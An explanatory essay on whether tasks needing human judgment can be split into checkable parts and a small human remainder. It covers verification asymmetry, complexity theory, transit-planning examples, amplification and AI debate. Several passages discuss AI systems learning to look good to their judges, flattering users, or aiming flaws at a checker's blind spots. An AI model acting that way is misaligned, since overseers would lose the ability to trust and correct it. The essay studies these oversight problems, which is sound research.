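# Whether tasks that need human judgment can be split into checkable parts and a small human remainder

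## What does it mean to split a task into checkable parts and a small human remainder?

Task decomposition means dividing work into smaller pieces that different workers can do or check separately. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems improve fastest where developers can score their attempts quickly and reliably. Wei's rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A neural network learns by adjusting itself after each scored attempt, so quick and accurate scores allow many useful adjustments. One of Wei's conditions for verifiability is "objective truth", meaning that everyone agrees what the good solutions are.

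Explaining a subject, designing a city's transit system and choosing a line of research all fail that condition. For example, nobody can write a complete test for a good explanation without relying at some point on what people find good. One hope is that such tasks still consist mostly of checkable work, so that people have to step in only at a few narrow points and machines can do the rest.

Wei's evidence for his rule is the record of AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare systems. Most benchmarks have easily verified answers, and AI systems have gone on to solve most of them. This record is biased, though, because tasks that are hard to score rarely become benchmarks. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong about software tasks, makes the same point and adds, citing admittedly anecdotal evidence, that AI models seem to do worse on tasks that people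 grade by hand. AI's success on checkable work is therefore well documented, but on its own it is weak evidence about how much of the work that seems uncheckable can in fact be checked.

### The terms, in one kitchen

Renovating a family's kitchen is a *judgment-laden task*, meaning that nobody can fully define its success without referring to what people judge to be good. An inspector can certify the wiring, but the renovation has still failed if the family hates cooking there.

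*Generation* means producing a candidate answer, design, proof or explanation. In the kitchen example, the designer draws a floor plan. *Verification* means deciding whether a candidate meets a stated requirement, as when somebody measures the plan to see whether a 60-centimetre dishwasher fits the gap. A person can do this without a machine, but somebody has to state the requirement.

*Decomposition* divides the task into subtasks that people or machines can do or check separately. In a kitchen renovation, these include plumbing, wiring, cabinets and tiles. *Framing* comes before decomposition and means deciding what the problem is and what would count as solving it. The family may ask for more cupboards when they are actually bothered that the cook stands with her back to everyone else, and a contractor who builds flawless cupboards has then solved the wrong problem. *Integration* is combining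 parts into a whole whose quality depends on how they fit together. For example, an oven and the drawer opposite may each meet their specifications but be impossible to open at the same time.

The *human remainder* is the set of decisions left to people after every checkable subtask has been delegated. In the kitchen example, it would include whether to give up the window seat for a bigger fridge. The *interface* is the set of points at which people give a system instructions or judge its output: the first conversation with the designer, the choice between two drawings, and the walk round at the end. The remainder can be large even when people communicate little through the interface. A family with strong, detailed tastes may tell the designer only "something modern", leaving him to make many of their decisions by guessing.

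A task can also be hard to check even when it requires little judgment. Wei's example is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. The goal is clear, but the evidence is slow to gather. *Benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" both for unclear goals and for clear goals whose achievement is hard to establish. More money, time or better instruments can help with a slow check, but they can't settle an unclear goal, such as what a family wants from its kitchen.

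### Where the hope comes from

One source of this idea is a worry in AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without human models, meaning representations of how people think or what they prefer or approve. Much safety research was instead building systems that learn from human approval. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a system with a good model of its judges might learn to look good to them, which would make the judges' audits less independent, and that software bugs would do more damage in a system that knows a great deal about people. A system that knows only about geometry and materials has much less knowledge it could use to manipulate anyone.

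Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge a problem with building systems that do not model people. Even if such a system were superb at proving theorems or could manufacture goods with atomic precision, it is far from obvious how anyone would use it to bring about a better future. People, or another system that does not model people, must first turn useful tasks into what Kumar and Garrabrant call "well-specified, human-independent tasks". They add that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and they find it hard to see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without human models. Their programme therefore depends on a step that nobody yet knows how to automate in this way. The idea of a small human remainder is, in effect, a guess that this step is small enough for people to do themselves.

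The other source is delegation. An employer who can check the result does not have to trust the worker. Contracts already depend on such checks. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that people can insure themselves against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged tomorrow, because a court can establish whether it rained. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the idea to AI agents that hire other agents. It calls delegation "trustless" where verification is easy, as with formal proofs. Open-ended research is at the opposite end, where the delegator needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

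Their answer is a rule called "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the subtask until the pieces match the available checks, such as automated unit tests (small programs that each test one piece of code) or formal proofs. *DelegateEval* (2026), which evaluates platforms for personal service agents, adopts the same rule and extends it from single tasks to whole platforms.

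The rule assumes that splitting a task eventually produces checkable parts. This is often plausible for complex work, since a long proof does break into short steps, but it may not hold for subjective work. Tomašev and colleagues give designing a compelling logo as an example of a highly subjective task. Even if the logo is split into colour, lettering and shape, someone still has to judge whether the whole is compelling. The framework allows for this by keeping a human remainder, though under other names. It calls for a human to specify what is valuable in such tasks and to give repeated feedback, and it lets the delegator reserve some subtasks for people. It also provides panels of human experts or AI agents for disputes, because people can disagree about subjective work even when the scoring criteria are precise.

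### What has to be true

Splitting a task that needs human judgment into checkable parts and a small human remainder requires three things. First, checking a part must take less effort than doing it, or the people who check might as well do the work themselves. Second, if every part is sound, the whole must be sound too, or somebody still has to judge the whole after every part has passed. Third, the work left for people must be small.

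Tasks differ in how much easier they are to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier, since with an answer key, or a good set of test cases for a program, each further check takes almost no work. But somebody still has to write the key or the tests, and that takes judgment. Keles, in a post on software verification, doubts that two people would come up with exactly the same tests for the same system, which means that choosing what to test already involves deciding what matters.

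The claims also depend on each other. When every part passes but the whole is still unsatisfactory, people must find out why, and the remainder grows. They may then write a new requirement, such as that the oven and drawer must be able to open at the same time, which makes the same failure checkable next time. Building codes and test suites grow this way. Each new requirement is a gain, but it comes after somebody has lived with the bad kitchen.

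### A transit system, part by part

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate their concern about audits with an AI system that designs the mass transit of a new city. The example is also a good test case here because it combines hard engineering with open questions about people. The subtasks can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Subtask | How to check it | What people must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable feasibility | Count whether the vehicles and drivers suffice for every departure, given driving and turnaround times | How much slack to leave for traffic, and how many late buses are tolerable |
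| Structural loads | Calculate whether a bridge or platform bears the heaviest expected load | The safety margin |
| Cost arithmetic | Add up wages, fuel and vehicles and compare the total with the budget | The budget, and whose costs count |
| Whom the system should serve | No check | The whole question |
| What counts as a good journey | No check until somebody sets a standard | The standard |

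Two engineers with the same figures should agree on the first three rows. The last column is less reassuring, because even the arithmetic depends on a threshold that somebody chose. Often that choice was settled long ago and engineers can reuse it, as they do with the safety margin for bridges. A new city will have fewer settled choices to draw on.

Whom to serve is a different sort of question. Human Transit's *Basics*, from the transit consultant Jarrett Walker's blog, illustrates it with a fictional town that owns 18 buses. To get as many riders as possible, the planner would run all 18 on the few busy roads, where a bus would always be coming soon, but some places would get no service. To put everyone near a stop, the planner would spread the buses over every street, but each route would run so rarely that few people could bear the wait. Both networks cost the same to operate. An optimiser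 could draw either one, and a checker could confirm that it is feasible and within budget, but the choice between them has "no technical answer", according to the post.

The same goes for a good journey, which involves trade-offs among waiting, walking, changing buses and standing in a crowd. Human Transit's *Los Angeles* (2015) reports that a plan for a frequent network there included a higher acceptable level of crowding at peak hours, and predicts a fight over it. Once an agency has set a maximum number of passengers per bus, anyone can check compliance by counting, but the count can't show whether the maximum is right.

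People dispute even the framing of the choice between riders and coverage. One reader of the 18-bus post objected that some towns have too little money to meet either goal, and that talk of a trade-off lets their councils avoid the real issue, the size of the budget. Walker replied that a bigger budget is still a fixed budget. Another reader pointed out that many real routes serve both purposes to some degree, so a clean percentage split misdescribes them. Checking a timetable would not have raised either objection. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly observe that, since the system is for people to use, it seems difficult to specify the task at all without some model of people.

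### Four meanings of "small"

A human remainder can be small because it involves few decisions, takes few hours, passes little information from people to the system, or has little influence on the result. People often treat these measures as one, but they can differ widely, as a real bus network shows.

When Houston redesigned its buses, Walker asked the transit agency's board how much of its operating budget it wanted to spend on attracting riders rather than on providing coverage. He estimated in Human Transit's *Houston's reimagined network* (2015) that only 55 to 60 percent of the existing service was where it would be if ridership were the only goal. After looking at several scenarios, the board asked for a design that devoted 80 percent to ridership. That one decision contained very little information, fewer than four bits if the board was choosing among the multiples of ten from 0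 to 100.

That answer had large consequences. Streetsblog Denver's *RTD's board told what it takes to increase ridership* (2019) quotes Walker saying that a quarter of the budget would move from coverage to ridership, and with no new money the plan had to cut low-ridership coverage service by about half. The decision was slow and difficult. The board attended workshops, as did a committee of stakeholders, who did an exercise to quantify how much service would leave the low-ridership areas. Public anger followed. Walker warns boards that sympathetic people, with crowds of friends, will say the board is destroying their lives, and that some of them will be right. He led the core design and then went home, while the board and its staff had to face the neighbourhoods that lost service.

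The board members gave the system only a percentage, but they needed a great deal of information to choose it responsibly, including scenarios, maps of the people affected, and testimony. Measuring the interface only by what people tell the system misses most of this work. Counting the percentage as the only human decision also leaves out Walker's part, since he supplied the question it answered.

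The human part can also involve many decisions but have little effect. A committee could spend months making hundreds of decisions about seat fabrics and the names of stops without changing who can get to work on time. A toy case from Kumar and Garrabrant is an extreme example of the reverse. In it, programmers get the sign of an AI system's objective wrong, which Kumar and Garrabrant argue is worse when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns something abstract like puzzles. The sign is also the smallest possible input, a single bit, and it determines whether the system pursues an outcome or its opposite.

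If people stay involved so that the result reflects what they want, their few choices should have a large effect on it. The desirable human remainder is therefore small in decisions, hours and information but large in influence. This combination also makes it vulnerable, because a mistake in one of those choices spreads through everything that the machines then build and correctly verify.

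## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Anyone who has the primes 101 and 103 can make the number 10403 with one multiplication. Someone who sees only 10403 needs longer to recognise it as a product of two primes. The obvious method is to divide it by each prime in turn, and all 25 primes below 100 leave a remainder before 101 divides it exactly. If whoever made the number also supplies 101 and 103, checking is easy. The checker multiplies them and then divides each by 2, 3, 5 and 7 to confirm that it is prime, which is enough for numbers this small.

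The pair of factors is a *witness*, extra information that makes a correct candidate easy to check. The work it saves grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a well-chosen product in a useful amount of time. Much of today's encryption relies on this difficulty. So whether work is easier to check than to do depends partly on what extra information the worker provides with it.

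### Witnesses and the class NP

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this idea precise. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as "Is this number the product of two primes?" The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 100, an algorithm whose step count is the cube of the length needs a million steps, while one whose step count doubles with each extra symbol needs about 10^30.

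The class NP contains the decision problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every "yes" input has a witness, of length at most polynomial in the length of the input, that makes the checker accept, and no witness makes it accept a "no" input. For example, recognising products of two primes is in NP because the factors serve as the witness and primality can be tested quickly.

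Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem directly. Whether the reverse holds is an open question. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, asks whether being able to check answers in polynomial time guarantees being able to find them in polynomial time, and warns that the matter is "kinda subtle". Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, which would mean that for some problems checking takes far less computation than solving. For delegated work, it matters that the definition provides witnesses only for "yes" answers, so a problem in NP may have no short way of showing that the answer is "no".

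### Wentworth's program that stops

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a very short LessWrong post, Wentworth (2022) argues that people who know complexity theory often draw the lesson that verification is generally easier than generation from a selected set of problems. NP is roughly the set of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so all that follows, he writes, is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

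His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This takes seconds, since a single line that prints a greeting will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. A client who asks for a program that halts and must judge whatever is submitted therefore faces a problem that no computer can solve in general.

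Several commenters said that the example changes the meaning of "generation". The worker usually has to answer a question that somebody else set, such as an equation to solve, but in the halting case he picks his own program. One commenter suggested products of two primes as a better example, because they are easy to make and hard to recognise. Another pointed out that if the problem is fixed and the checker may choose what kind of proof to accept, checking never has to take more work than solving, because the checker could always run the solving algorithm herself.

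That last point is correct when the worker and checker face the same question, but delegated work is often closer to Wentworth's case. When a family asks for a floor plan, the designer can choose a layout he understands, and the family has to judge it whether or not they understand it. A comment under Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), applies this to software, where writing code yourself is often easier than validating someone else's.

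### Sending unclear work back

The most practical reply to Wentworth was that a client doesn't have to judge every possible candidate. A commenter compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The worker can easily make a twelve-inch pile. If he brings one of 6.0000001 inches, the client would need very precise instruments and a philosophical account of "tall" to judge it, but she can ask him to make it taller instead. Similarly, a client who asked for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one. She can send it back and ask for another without settling whether it halts.

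The client can also demand a witness or restrict the form of the work. For example, a program with no loops and no recursive calls (places where a program calls itself) certainly halts, and a simple scan confirms that it has none. This rule rejects many programs that would halt, but an honest worker can easily comply with it. Another commenter described how websites do this when they let users post in a simple formatting language instead of raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML is harmless. Such rules also exclude good work in unfamiliar forms. That matters little for halting programs, but it may matter a great deal for the design of a new city's transit, where the best network might be unlike any the checkers have seen.

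Sending work back for another try works only when the checker notices that she is unsure. A comment in the 2024 discussion divides hard-to-verify work into cases where the checker is unsure, and so can reject the work or ask for an explanation, and cases where she is confident but has overlooked something. The confident mistakes are the dangerous ones. According to a reply in the 2022 thread, a worker who wants to deceive her will look for those cases, so the "try again" rule gives little protection against him.

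Even when checking takes much less time than doing the work, a client can gain little from it if most of the candidates are bad. Suppose that a job takes ten hours to do and one hour to check, and that the check passes every good candidate and one in ten of the bad ones. If half the candidates are good, then out of every 100 the client accepts 50 good and 5 bad, so about one accepted piece in eleven is bad. If only one candidate in ten is good, she accepts 10 good and 9 bad. She still spends only about five hours checking, on average, for each piece she accepts, which is half the time the job would have taken her, but almost half of what she accepts is bad. The result is worse still if the worker aims at her blind spots, because more than one in ten of his bad candidates will pass.

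Work can be hard to check even without deception. Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that AI coding assistants produce plausible-looking code that is harder to review than obviously wrong code, and he cites studies in which AI-assisted code contained more bugs that got past review. He adds that human code review worked because author and reviewer kept roughly the same pace. No developer could write ten thousand meaningful lines a day, but AI systems can, so reading the code now takes far longer than producing it. Checking can therefore take less time than a person would need to write the same code, but more than a machine needs. Monperrus concludes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to review code as well as write it. People would then have to decide how far to trust the AI reviewer.

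### "There is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

The optimists in the 2022 thread pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Others replied that these cases look easy only because the standard is low, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. The optimists answered that nobody would feel competent to write, either, if including an error carried the same penalty. That seems fair, since a comparison between checking and doing has to hold both to the same standard. The optimists also argued that a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work.

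The argument then turned to security, where the two sides were partly talking about different claims. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. If one of them makes the program leak a password, anyone who knows that input can quickly demonstrate the flaw. The input is a witness for the claim "there is a flaw". The claim "there is no flaw" concerns every input, and a computer that tried a billion inputs a second would need around 10^22 years to test them all. Problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses belong to a class called co-NP. Whether a program is free of such flaws is one of these problems, because a single bad input proves that the answer is no. A commenter made the same observation about plans, noting that even when a plan contains no hidden message, reading it does not make that easy to verify.

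Some claims that nothing is wrong are still easy to check. "No smaller number above 1 divides 101" is a claim about 99 numbers, but four divisions settle it because mathematicians have proved that the rest are unnecessary. A formal proof can likewise cover every input to a program at once, even when there are 10^38 of them. One commenter pointed out that people use "verification" for two different questions. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but a computer can easily check a proof that it does. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) is an essay that presents formal methods as a way to oversee AI systems. Its addendum, on a geometry result that OpenAI announced in May 2026, predicts that informal expert review will not scale by itself as arguments from AI models become more superhuman. It recommends proofs in systems such as Lean, a language in which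 a computer checks every step.

Where no such proof exists, the optimists proposed that AI systems look for flaws and people confirm them. Their evidence came from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. One commenter who had looked at a few entries thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. This fits the theory, but it is only one person's impression. The opposing commenter replied that people would usually fail to notice a flaw that was hard to confirm even after someone named it, so not having seen such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested that juries are unreliable because jurors can't verify real errors that lawyers point out, although another participant noted that courts may also explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them.

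The optimist's answer was to look at cases where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it by breaking in. This is a strong reply for software, but it works less well for a misleading explanation or a badly chosen research direction, where no test is as decisive as a break-in. Long arguments whose flaws are hard to locate raise a further problem, which is part of the question of whether sound parts add up to a sound whole.

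Another commenter asked what happens when the process ends. An AI system identifies a problem, people fix it, and the cycle repeats. The goal is for the system to report no more problems and for people to have reason to believe it. How much they can trust that report depends on how good the system is at finding flaws. Developers can measure this by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than unintended ones. The commenter also noted that problems can be easy to fix separately and hard to fix together. A medical test can avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm, or avoid missed cases by always raising one, but avoiding both is difficult.

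### Easier than doing, or easy enough

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth used the question to explain a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often relied on the idea that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes something stronger, that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth believes the opposite. He thinks that if he deeply researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Such defects persist because buyers who don't know what to look for don't reward companies for fixing them. He expects similar unnoticed defects when people ask AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because he thinks the people delegating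 it don't understand well enough what they want or what to pay attention to.

One commenter noted that Christiano had not replied, but others disputed the portrait of his view. The most useful objection was that "verification is easier than generation" and "verification is easy" are different claims. The commenter who raised it said he shared Christiano's intuitions, and that unnoticed defects in his refrigerator mattered little to him unless building a better one from scratch would also have been easier. Another wrote that he could tell that his water bottle was watertight and that his pepper grinder ground pepper, though he could make neither. Wentworth replied that he had often noticed a sore neck at his desk and only later worked out that the screen was badly placed. He argued that it is easy to buy properties that are easy to verify, such as a chair's ability to hold a person up, but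 that these typically don't include everything people care about.

Neither side had systematic evidence. Wentworth put the chance that Christiano was basically right about verification at roughly zero. When a commenter objected that the post gave far too little evidence for so strong a claim, he replied that he hadn't been trying to convince people of it. Another commenter, unlike Wentworth, had mostly discovered good features when learning more about popular household products. Another reply said the disagreement could be tested, but only by researching a great many objects in depth. Even so, the thread helps clarify what the first claim has to mean. A buyer who could never build a refrigerator gains from buying one despite its defects, which shows that delegating is better than going without. But if AI systems are meant to supply most of the value of a task, people also need checks that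 cover most of what they value. Otherwise a system rewarded for passing the checks has the same incentive as the refrigerator company to neglect everything else.

Participants in the same thread argued about whether complexity theory applies to such choices at all. Asked about problems outside NP, one replied that most real-world problems are outside it, and gave the example of buying a refrigerator. To put that choice in NP, he would have to write down a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logical operations that outputs yes or no, which accepts a refrigerator exactly when it is the best one for him by his long-term values. He had no idea how to write one, even if the circuit could contain a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as his long-term values.

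Another commenter replied that this stretches the word "problem", because complexity theory deals with formal questions. Counting the ways to make a logical formula true is probably outside NP, but it has a simple procedure, which is to try every combination and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, for choosing the best refrigerator. If somebody could write a quick formula that scored each refrigerator correctly, the problem would be easy, since a computer could score them all and pick the highest. Choosing a refrigerator therefore has no complexity class, rather than a harder one, because there is no written test for the best choice. More computing power would not help. Even if an AI system gave the buyer a flawless proof that one model was best for him, he would still have to judge whether its assumptions about his values were right.

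Checking can also be harder at one level of a job than at another. A programmer in the thread said he got lost when a colleague implemented one step in the middle of his plan, and preferred to do that step himself. He found reviewing a finished feature much faster than building it. But he often couldn't tell whether it was the right feature without knowing the whole project, or whether the project was right for the company without making that decision himself. Smaller pieces of work aren't necessarily easier to check, because a fragment may be harder to judge than a finished piece with a clear purpose.

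### What makes a task checkable

Wei breaks checkability down into five properties. The transit case from the previous section shows how differently two questions about one system can score.

| Wei's property | Are there enough vehicles for the timetable? | Will riders think it a good service? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are | Yes, once the agency decides how much slack to allow | Riders want different things |
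| Fast: checking takes a few seconds | A computer counts in seconds | Riders need months of use |
| Scalable: many solutions at the same time | Thousands of timetables in parallel | One network at a time in each city |
| Low noise: the verdict follows quality closely | The count is exact | Ridership also moves with fuel prices and the weather |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Rank by vehicles short or spare | The ranking depends on whom the agency asks |

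Wei reports that most popular benchmarks meet the first four properties but score each answer only as right or wrong, so developers average over many questions to get a graded score. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, the type of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by guessing and checking on a large scale.

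Wei also describes cases where checking takes longer than proposing. For example, fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. He connects this to Brandolini's law, which says that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. But fact-checking is slow largely because the reader lacks the writer's sources. An honest writer who kept notes could attach a source to each statement with little effort, and readers could send back essays without sources. Readers would still have some checking to do, because a source only shows that somebody else made the claim.

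Wei's diet of bison and broccoli is a different sort of case, because its inventor has no evidence to give a checker until people have eaten it for years. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists similar products, including zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose developers recognised the problems only after building and selling them, sometimes decades later. Demanding better documentation can't speed up the check in such cases.

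Preparing a check in advance helps most when it will be used on many candidates. Suppose that reading a program closely takes an hour, and that writing a good set of tests takes 40 hours, after which each program takes a minute to test. The tests save time overall from about the 41st program onward. A school that sets the same exercise every year clearly gains, but a family renovating one kitchen would not, unless a computer was going to propose hundreds of layouts. Even with many candidates, preparation may only partly work. Wei's example is the request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous ones settles many answers quickly, but an unfamiliar name still takes work to check. Tests can also miss serious faults. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, but successfully posting a photo does not show that the site is secure, and code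 can pass its tests and still be unusable.

### People as judges of arguments

There is also psychological evidence that checking can be easier than doing. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), reviews experiments on reasoning and concludes that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments but more objective and demanding when they evaluate the arguments of others. He argues that this is because human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading and assessing other people. Someone who makes an argument has little need to anticipate every objection, since the other side will raise the ones that matter. The listener has good reason to be careful, because a poor argument could mislead her.

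The standard illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people working alone immediately think the ball costs ten cents, then look for reasons to support that answer instead of testing it. The correct answer is five cents. In groups, a single member who has the right answer nearly always convinces the others. People who read an argument for the right answer are equally likely to change their minds whether or not they were very confident in the wrong one. Groups do better than individuals on such problems among college students, ten-year-olds and five-year-olds, and among French, Japanese and Maya participants.

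This is good evidence that people can recognise a sound argument that they failed to find, but the puzzle's answer is easy to check. Once somebody proposes five cents, anyone can add $0.05 to $1.05 and get $1.10. Discussion helps less where no such check exists. Mercier plots group performance relative to individual performance, and his scale runs up to three times the individual level for problems with a demonstrably correct answer, but only to 1.3 times for detecting lies, forecasting events, diagnosing patients and deciding court cases. Tasks that depend on human judgment are more like this second set, so people are probably still better at judging answers to them than at producing answers, but only modestly.

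Mercier's conditions also limit what the evidence can support. Discussion works when the participants share at least an interest in holding accurate beliefs, which an adversary would not. People evaluate arguments most critically when the arguments challenge their beliefs, whereas people who already agree tend to accumulate poorly examined arguments for their shared view. An AI system that learned to give its users the answers they favoured would therefore meet their weakest scrutiny. There is also some dispute about how objectively people evaluate arguments. When they hear arguments against their views and can't discuss them, they sometimes come to hold those views more strongly. Mercier attributes this to the counterarguments they produce, which go unanswered, rather than to biased evaluation, but he lists as an open question whether prior beliefs distort evaluation.

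### When the first claim holds

Checking a part is reliably easier than doing it when someone can state the requirement in advance and the worker can show, in a way the checker can follow, that the part meets it. Bus timetables, wiring and proofs in Lean usually satisfy both conditions. To show that nothing is wrong anywhere, as with security, the worker has to supply a proof or a short list of cases known to be enough to check. Otherwise the checker can only search for flaws, and checking is reliably easier only where people can tolerate missing some. They can tolerate missing fewer if the worker may be trying to deceive them, because the remaining flaws will be the ones the worker expected them to miss.

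The comparison should also include the work of stating the requirement. In the 2024 thread, the participant who discussed refrigerators imagined outsourcing part of an app and receiving a large block of code. Formal verification tools could in principle confirm that the code did what he wanted. In practice, he wrote, expressing what he wanted in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, assuming he understood what he wanted well enough to express it. A transit agency can reuse a requirement such as a bridge's safety margin with almost no extra work. But it would have to work out for itself what counts as a good journey in a new city, and that could easily take more work than drawing the routes.

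## Do sound parts add up to a sound whole?

Suppose a job divides into 50 steps and a checker has approved all of them, but each approved step still has a 1 percent chance of containing an error she missed. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 50 steps are sound is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one is wrong. To bring that risk down to 5 percent, she would have to cut the chance of a missed error to about 0.1 percent for every step.

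The errors may not be independent. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 1 percent chance of error. If one misunderstanding runs through the whole job, the chance of at least one error could be as low as 1 percent, but then all 50 steps would be wrong together. If errors never occur together, the chance is 50 percent, the highest it can be. How the steps combine matters even more. A chain of reasoning fails if any step fails, but a majority vote can be right even when many votes are wrong. If 51 independent surveys each have a 10 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong less than once in a trillion times.

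Parts can be sound on their own and still clash, like an oven and a drawer that can't open at the same time. Fifty parts form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of clashing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one clash would be about 71 percent. In most designs, most pairs have little to do with each other, an arrangement Herbert Simon called near-decomposability, so nobody needs to inspect all 1,225. But somebody has to know which pairs matter, and checking one part at a time won't reveal that.

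Checking a small random sample of an argument's steps is likely to catch widespread errors but miss a single fatal one. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, a checker who reads 10 at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, and she would have to read 500 to have an even chance. If 100 of the steps are flawed, reading 10 catches at least one flaw about 65 percent of the time.

### People consulting people

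Much of the theory of splitting up reasoning comes from AI safety research on how to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes *factored cognition* as a person dividing a difficult task into subtasks, each of which people can solve in a manageable time.

Christiano's version, *amplification*, uses this idea to train an AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) summarise it in *AI safety via debate*. A person who can't answer a question writes subquestions whose answers would let her work it out. For example, to decide which of two bus networks would attract more riders, she might ask how many people live near each stop and how long they would wait. The system answers the subquestions and she combines the answers. Developers then train the system on her original question and the combined answer,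 so that it learns to give answers of that quality directly. The improved system can help her with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Because her time is scarce, developers also train models to write the subquestions and combine the answers as she would.

Christiano's idealised version of this process is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because everyone consulted can consult others in the same way. Suppose the first person has one hour and may ask ten questions, each question goes to a copy of her with an hour and ten questions of her own, and this continues for five levels below her. The tree then contains 111,111 people, who together do more than 55 working years of thinking, although nobody works for longer than an hour.

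This tree may not be able to match one person who thought for 55 years. People often learn what to ask from the answer to their last question, and someone with an hour can go back and forth only a few times. Suppose, as a simplification, that each answer improves her understanding by 10 percent. Eight questions would roughly double it, while a hundred would multiply it by nearly 14,000. Helpers could suggest better questions, but only if she first explained everything she had worked out so far.

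Everything the people in the tree learn also has to pass through written messages. A helper asked to estimate ridership at one bus stop may notice that the city plans to move the hospital, which would change the whole network. If he returns only his estimate, nobody above him hears about the hospital. The research organisation Ought ran experiments that put people in roughly this position.

The case for trusting such a tree is an inductive argument that if a trustworthy person combines answers from trustworthy assistants, the result is trustworthy, and so is the next assistant that learns from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, challenged amplification in 2018 by questioning whether good qualities survive this process. One weak point is the copying, because an assistant that learns to imitate a careful person may also pick up something else. Testing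 a sample of its answers can't rule this out, just as testing can't rule out security flaws.

Combining the parts is another weak point, because a system made up of well-meaning people can still mislead. In Wentworth's example, someone far down the tree ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a gripping argument. If the person above him finds it gripping too, she passes it on. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people felt most compelled to repeat, whether or not they were true.

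Some defenders of amplification suggested spending 90 or even 99 percent of the tree's effort on monitoring, incentives and training in good reasoning. Human organisations can't devote that much effort to these things, but a tree of cheap copies might. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work itself, which seemed about as hard as the problem it was supposed to solve. Defenders also suggested letting people in the tree run experiments, so that evidence would often contradict a catchy but false claim as it moved up the tree. That could help with many scientific questions, but less with the choice between two bus networks that nobody has built.

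### Debate over one disputed step

Irving and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which one told her the most true and useful things. In their example about where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the most damaging point against the other instead of listing everything good and bad about each place, so the judge hears a single line of argument. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about all the arguments she didn't hear.

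The proposal relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. They show why it could be true with an example about counting primes, which also works with small numbers. There are 25 primes below 100. If Alice claims that there are 26, she must say how many are in each half, perhaps 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that there are only 10 above 50, so he disputes that half, and Alice must divide it again. After about seven rounds she is defending a claim about one number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. She has checked one number instead of a hundred, and for primes up to a trillion the game would take only about 40 rounds.

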